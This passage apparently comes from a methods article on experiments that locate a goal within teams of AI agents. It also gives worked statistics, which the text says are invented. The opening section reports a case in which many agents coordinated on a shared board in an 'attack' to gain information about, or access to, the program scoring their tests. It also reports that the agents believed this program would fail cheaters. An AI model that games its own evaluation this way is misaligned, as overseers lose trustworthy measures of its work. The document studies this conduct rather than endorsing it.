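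Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and activity fell sharply. By then, all eleven agents that the investigators' analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were gone. This looks like a removal experiment, but it would be hasty to conclude that the coordinators had been holding the group to its aim.

But many ordinary members disappeared along with the coordinators, so the drop does not show what losing the coordinators alone would have done. Another reason Wijk and colleagues give for the drop is that the attack had not produced the results the agents wanted, though they do not know why so many agents stopped at once. Some coordination also continued, since another agent had become an important coordinator by 13 July.

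The board did carry some things from one set of agents to the next. On 13 July, for example, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically so that others could not impersonate them, and a later group that rediscovered the board adopted the practice. So a record can preserve a way of working after the members change, but this example does not show that it can preserve a goal.

OpenAI had also done something close to erasing the record. On 6 July, before these agents started, it replaced the system that held an earlier board, which wiped that board's messages. By 8 July new agents were using new boards, and the founder of the main one did not know another board already existed. The agents must therefore have brought whatever led them to seek each other's help. Most were copies of one model, and many had impossible tasks. It is unclear whether the earlier board served the same aim,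 because Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the wipe.

To reconstruct the motive, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model tag the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing several tags per agent. It tagged 97 as wanting information about, or access to, the program that would score their tests. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The researchers did not have time to check these tags in detail. Taken at face value, the tags also suggest that most agents had their own reason to take part and were not just following a leader.

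That reason may still have come partly from the board. The agents believed that the scoring program would check how they had solved their tasks and fail those that had cheated, but OpenAI had set up no such check. Agents could get this idea from a published paper about the test, but the founder also passed it on to its successor on the board. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain if each was pursuing only its own score.

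I can't confidently pick one of the five hypotheses from this evidence. Full copies of a similar aim, a shared record that turned that aim into joint projects, and coordinators who divided up the work could all have played a part. Wijk and colleagues report no controlled removal, and they could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. To separate the explanations, someone would have to run similar agents in a sealed simulation, with an empty board in some runs and without the coordinators in others.

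### Why a distributed goal can collapse with the leader

The agents on the board could all read one another's messages, but in the six-agent team everything goes through the orchestrator. Removing the orchestrator therefore makes a distributed goal look exactly like one that the orchestrator holds.

Take the three-vote team again, and suppose that the workers' votes reach each other only through the orchestrator. Let *r* be the probability that the votes get through. Then

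persistence = *r* × 0.991.

If *r* is 0.91, persistence is 0.90. Deleting the orchestrator reduces both to zero, although all five workers still recognise errors as reliably as before. Persistence would also fall from 0.90 to about zero in a team whose orchestrator held the only copy of the target.

The collapse is about equally likely under both hypotheses, so it is not evidence for one over the other, and repeating the deletion would not change that.

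Before deleting the orchestrator, the experimenter could let the workers message each other directly and count their own votes, then check that persistence is still about 0.90. After the deletion, persistence should stay near 0.90 if the three-vote hypothesis is right, but still collapse if the leader hypothesis is right.

The table below gives the predictions for the original team, in which all messages pass through the orchestrator and the workers wait for its go-ahead before acting. The neutral stand-in forwards messages, gives the go-ahead and counts any votes by the usual rule, but has no target. To cut the links, the experimenter keeps all six agents and gives each a standing go-ahead, but blocks the messages between them. When a worker leaves, the others take over its tasks.

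Some predictions need further assumptions. The prediction "old outcome" assumes that the workers do not defer to the leader's new target. If they obeyed the leader despite having their own copies of the goal, the team would look like one in which the leader holds the goal. The bottom row assumes that no agent remembers what the record contained.

| Test | Leader holds the goal | Every member has a copy | Three of five workers needed | Only in the workers' combination | Shared record |
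|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader deleted | Collapse | Collapse | Collapse | Collapse | Collapse |
| Neutral stand-in | Collapse | Persists | Persists | Persists | Persists |
| Leader's target changed | New outcome | Old outcome | Old outcome | Old outcome | Old outcome |
| Workers removed one by one | Persists while enough remain to do the work | Persists while enough remain to do the work | Declines slightly, then collapses at the third removal | Can collapse at the first removal | Persists while enough remain to do the work |
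| Links cut | Collapse | Persists | Collapse | Collapse | Persists |
| Record erased | Persists | Persists | Persists | Persists | Collapse |

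## A worked case: a team that stops persisting without its orchestrator

The six-agent team reaches its usual outcome in 90 of 100 disturbed runs, but in 8 of 100 after an experimenter deletes the orchestrator. This section applies the checks to that result in order. The team, its results and the probabilities used to interpret them are all invented.

### Before the first run

The experimenter writes down the task, the disturbance and the success criterion before running anything. The task is to write a report in English from a folder of documents. Halfway through, the experimenter pastes three Spanish paragraphs into the draft. The run succeeds if a language-detection program finds all three in English an hour later. The experimenter records crashes separately from runs that finish but fail the criterion.

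Each condition runs once on each of the same 100 folders, which cover different subjects. Running one folder 100 times would be easier but much less informative. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) found that, in experiments on how many steps ahead language models reason, intervals became a median of 4.1 times wider after allowing for trials that shared a prompt and a history. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so if the intervals widened as much here, 100 runs on one folder would be about as informative as six independent runs.

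The experimenter also picks two control tasks in advance. In one, the team converts a folder of files to another format. In the other, the user asks the team to translate a Spanish document, which takes the same skill as the main task but doesn't require anyone to notice that something is wrong.

### The deletion result

The figure of 8 in 100 is only an estimate of the team's underlying success rate. The usual 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 0.03 to 0.13. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 100-question tests and found that such intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For a proportion *p* from *n* runs, the Wilson interval is

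[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

Wilson's interval runs from 0.04 to 0.15 for 8 successes in 100, and from 0.83 to 0.94 for the intact team's 90. The choice of method matters most when nearly all runs fail or nearly all succeed. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that the usual interval has zero width if every run fails, as though no future run could succeed. With no successes in 100 runs, Wilson's interval would run from 0 to 0.04.

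The control tasks collapse too. File conversion falls from 95 successes to 6, and translation on request from 94 to 5. So far the experimenter has no reason to think that the deletion affected this goal in particular.

The experimenter then tests the workers by saving the team's state in each of the 92 failed runs, copying one worker and telling the copy to translate a Spanish paragraph. The copy does so in 89 of the runs. But in 80 of the 92, the workers had been waiting for the orchestrator or had lacked permission to save, so they could not use that skill during the run itself.

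The team has restored English in 3 runs after ten minutes, in 8 after an hour and in 9 by the next day, so there is no sign of a late recovery or of another agent taking charge. Undisturbed runs also stop within minutes of the deletion.

A real team gives a reason to test persistence with a fresh disturbance rather than by the eventual quality of the work. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) describes five agents working on a scientific puzzle, one of which organised the others for about five hours. The team's best score was 60.3 when that agent took charge, 67.9 at its last post and 73.05 at the end. The others evidently kept making progress after that post. But a best score can never fall, so it could not have shown that the team had lost its direction. Nobody had removed the leader, either.

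### Two continuations

The experimenter now replaces the orchestrator with the neutral stand-in, the script that forwards messages but has no target. The team then converts files in 93 of 100 runs and translates on request in 91, so the script coordinates well enough for ordinary work.

In a separate set of runs, the team has its real orchestrator again. The experimenter changes the orchestrator's own target from English to French just before pasting in the Spanish paragraphs. The user's request and any copies held by the workers still specify English. A run counts as following the change if the pasted paragraphs end up in French.

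| Invented result | Runs out of 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First continuation: English restored with the stand-in | 78 | 0.69 to 0.85 |
| First continuation: French target followed | 9 | 0.05 to 0.16 |
| Second continuation: English restored with the stand-in | 11 | 0.06 to 0.19 |
| Second continuation: French target followed | 86 | 0.78 to 0.91 |

In the first continuation, most of the damage came from leaving the orchestrator's place empty, since filling it with a script recovers 0.70 of the lost 0.82. The remaining 0.12 has an interval of about 0.02 to 0.22, so the orchestrator probably did something besides forwarding messages, perhaps catching mistakes that the workers missed. But the team still returns to English when the orchestrator is aiming for French. Whatever keeps it in English must be available outside the orchestrator, and the experimenter would have to remove workers,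 cut links and erase records to find out where.

In the second continuation, the script hardly helps. The workers can translate and have permission to save, yet they leave the Spanish paragraphs unchanged. When the orchestrator is present, they translate into whatever language it is aiming for.

### How much evidence each test provides

A *likelihood ratio* compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. Here the leader hypothesis is that only the orchestrator has the target. The worker hypothesis is that every worker has a copy and acts on it when messages and permission are available. To calculate anything, the experimenter has to assume a rate for each test:

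| What the experimenter counts | Assumed rate, leader hypothesis | Assumed rate, worker hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| English restored after deletion | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| English restored with the stand-in | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| French target followed | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The worker hypothesis gets a slightly higher rate after deletion because a worker with its own copy may occasionally act without waiting. For 8 successes and 92 failures, the ratio in favour of the worker hypothesis is

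(0.10/0.05)⁸ × (0.90/0.95)⁹² = 256 × 0.0069 ≈ 1.8.

The statistician Richard Royall regarded a likelihood ratio of 8 as moderately strong evidence and 32 as strong, according to the textbook chapter *Likelihoods*. By that standard, a ratio of 1.8 is very weak evidence. With 7 successes instead of 8, the ratio would have slightly favored the other hypothesis.

The same calculation for the stand-in gives about 10⁵⁶ in favour of the workers in the first continuation, and about 10⁴⁸ in favour of the leader in the second. These figures are not credible, because the calculation treats the assumed rates as exact and the test as flawless. All 100 runs use the same script, so if it accidentally passes on the target, it does so in every run.

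A more sensible calculation allows for a flawed test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the script gives a misleading result, either because it leaks the target or because it coordinates the workers so badly that they cannot use their own copies. A high success rate then has a probability of about 0.90 under the worker hypothesis and 0.10 under the leader hypothesis, a ratio of 9 in favor of the worker hypothesis. In the second continuation, the ratio is 9 in favor of the leader hypothesis. Another thousand runs with the same script would not raise the ratio, but a second script by a different programmer might.

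Changing the target can also mislead. There may be a 5% chance that the orchestrator ignores the edit even if it normally directs the team from its own copy. It seems more likely, say 20%, that workers with their own copies would follow a leader whose target is now French, because language models are trained to follow instructions. The first continuation then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05 = 16 in favour of the workers, and the second gives 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 in favour of the leader.

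If the two tests' errors are independent, their ratios multiply. The products are 144 for the workers in the first continuation and about 43 for the leader in the second. Including the deletion changes these to about 255 and 24. The case for the leader is therefore weaker than one might infer from the figure of 86 in 100, mainly because an obedient agent can look like one with no target of its own.

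### A result in between

Real results may be less clear. Suppose the team with the stand-in restores English in 45 of 100 runs. When the orchestrator's target changes, the paragraphs end up in French in 48 of 100 runs, in English in 41 and in a mixture in 11.

With the assumed rates, and ignoring flaws in the tests, the stand-in result favours the worker hypothesis by about 52,000 to 1, and the other result favours the leader hypothesis by about 14,000 to 1. Both ratios are correct but not useful, because 0.45 is far from both the 0.10 and the 0.80 that the hypotheses predict. *Likelihoods* gives a simpler example. If a coin lands heads 50 times in 100, the result favours a 30% chance of heads over an 80% chance by a factor of about 800,000, although the coin is most likely fair.

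The experimenter should then look for a third hypothesis, such as that the runs are of two kinds. If the team restored English in 41 of the 50 runs with short reports but only 4 of the 50 with long ones, the workers may start with the user's request for English and later lose it. *Agent Team Work Zone* (Wang, 2026) describes how this can happen in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which condenses long conversations into summaries that can blur an agent's role and commitments. The experimenter thought of dividing the runs by length only after seeing the results, so testing this explanation requires a new set of folders.

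Another possibility is that the orchestrator does several jobs, only some of which depend on its target. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) describes leaders made up of a few explicit actions, so an experimenter can remove or replace one and leave the others running. The stand-in could be varied in the same way, with one version also asking each worker to check another's paragraphs, without naming a language. If that raised success from 45 to 80, the workers had mainly been missing a prompt to check.

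If neither idea works, the experimenter can still report the result: "With a stand-in, the team restored English in 45 of 100 runs (95% interval 0.36 to 0.55). When we changed the orchestrator's target to French, the team used French in 48 of 100 (0.38 to 0.58). The orchestrator's target and something outside the orchestrator both affect the language, but we do not know how they interact."

### A plan file that disappears with the orchestrator

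The second continuation seemed to favour the leader. But if the orchestrator kept a plan file in its own working folder, where the workers could read it, and the software erases that folder whenever the orchestrator stops, then every run with the stand-in also lacked the plan file.

According to Wang, ending the leader's session in recent versions of Claude Code's agent teams also ends its teammates and deletes the team's configuration, but leaves the shared task list on disk. Reopening the session brings back the leader without the teammates. An experimenter who ended the session to remove the leader would also remove all the workers.

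*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) studied teams that had to trade off a safety goal against a business goal. Combining a designated safety lead with a safety specification written by a coordinating agent most reliably made the teams behave like a single agent. Because the lead and the document were combined, this result does not show how much each contributed.

To catch the problem, the experimenter lists the files, running processes and permissions before and after the deletion, and puts back everything except the orchestrator. If a plan file was missing, four conditions separate its effect from the orchestrator's:

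| English restored, out of 100 | Plan file in place | Plan file erased |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator present | 90 | 84 |
| Stand-in present | 80 | 11 |

The verdict changes, because the team can return to English with either the orchestrator or the file and fails only when it has lost both. The earlier result of 86 runs in French doesn't contradict this, since an orchestrator with a new target could have rewritten the file. Without the bottom-left cell, the experimenter would have concluded that the orchestrator had the only copy of the goal.

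### How many runs, and how many members

The deletion never needed 100 runs. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number of runs needed in each condition to tell two success rates apart:

*n* = [1.96√(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *m* is the average of *p*₁ and *p*₂. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 0.90 and 0.08 the answer is about five runs per condition, though the approximation is rough for numbers that small.

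Smaller effects are much more expensive. Suppose that removing worker 4 lowers persistence from 0.90 to 0.80. Then *m* is 0.85 and

*n* = (0.990 + 0.421)² / 0.01 ≈ 199.

With 100 runs per condition, the experimenter would miss the difference about half the time. Telling 0.90 from 0.85 takes about 686 runs per condition. The experimenter could reasonably use fewer runs on deleting the orchestrator and more on the stand-in and the workers.

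Testing many members creates a different risk, that of false alarms. If removing any one of 20 members makes no difference, and the tests are independent with a 5% chance of a false alarm each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the true persistence is 0.90 whichever member is missing, the lowest of the 20 results would still average about 84 in 100, so reporting only that result would make a chance difference look like an effect of removing that member.

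*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which this happened. One task's score seemed to improve by 0.300 under a new configuration, but when the experimenters repeated the comparison, both configurations scored 0.800 every time.

One remedy is the Holm correction. For the 15 possible pairs in a team of six, the experimenter ranks the *p*-values and counts the smallest as significant only if it is below 0.05/15, the next only if it is below 0.05/14, and so on, stopping at the first failure. At the strictest of these thresholds, telling 0.90 from 0.80 takes about 360 runs per condition instead of 199. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) made 78 comparisons between AI configurations, and after the correction its single-run design could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.115 to 0.266, depending on the pair.

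Neurologists who test thousands of points in the brain face the same trade-off. *Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion‐Symptom Mapping Analyses* found that a strict correction of this general kind produced the fewest false positives. A more lenient one detected more of the true target region but produced the most false positives.

The other remedy is to use new runs for the final test. Lu and colleagues ranked the members of their teams on 100 tasks and then tested the resulting changes on 200 different ones. With the six-agent team, the experimenter can screen every member with a few runs each, pick the one whose removal has the most striking effect, and report only the effect of removing it again on new folders. With either remedy, the experimenter should also state how many members and pairs they tried.

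### Three ways to word the finding

Take the second continuation again, and suppose that the experimenter has confirmed that the plan file stayed in place throughout. One way to write up the result would be:

"Persistence fell from 0.90 to 0.08 when we deleted the orchestrator, so the team's goal resides in the orchestrator."

This claims too much. It relies on the deletion, which hardly distinguishes the hypotheses, and leaves out the two tests that do. A more cautious experimenter might write:

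"Deleting an agent can disrupt the others, so our experiments reveal nothing about where the goal resides."

This claims too little, because the disruption undermines only the deletion. The data support something closer to this:

When the orchestrator's target changed to French, the team followed it in 86 of 100 runs (95% interval 0.78 to 0.91). The team restored English in only 11 of 100 runs (0.06 to 0.19) when a stand-in that passed on messages but had no target replaced the orchestrator. On this task, the team's return to English therefore probably depended on a target that the orchestrator supplied, although the workers may have had copies of that target that they did not act on.
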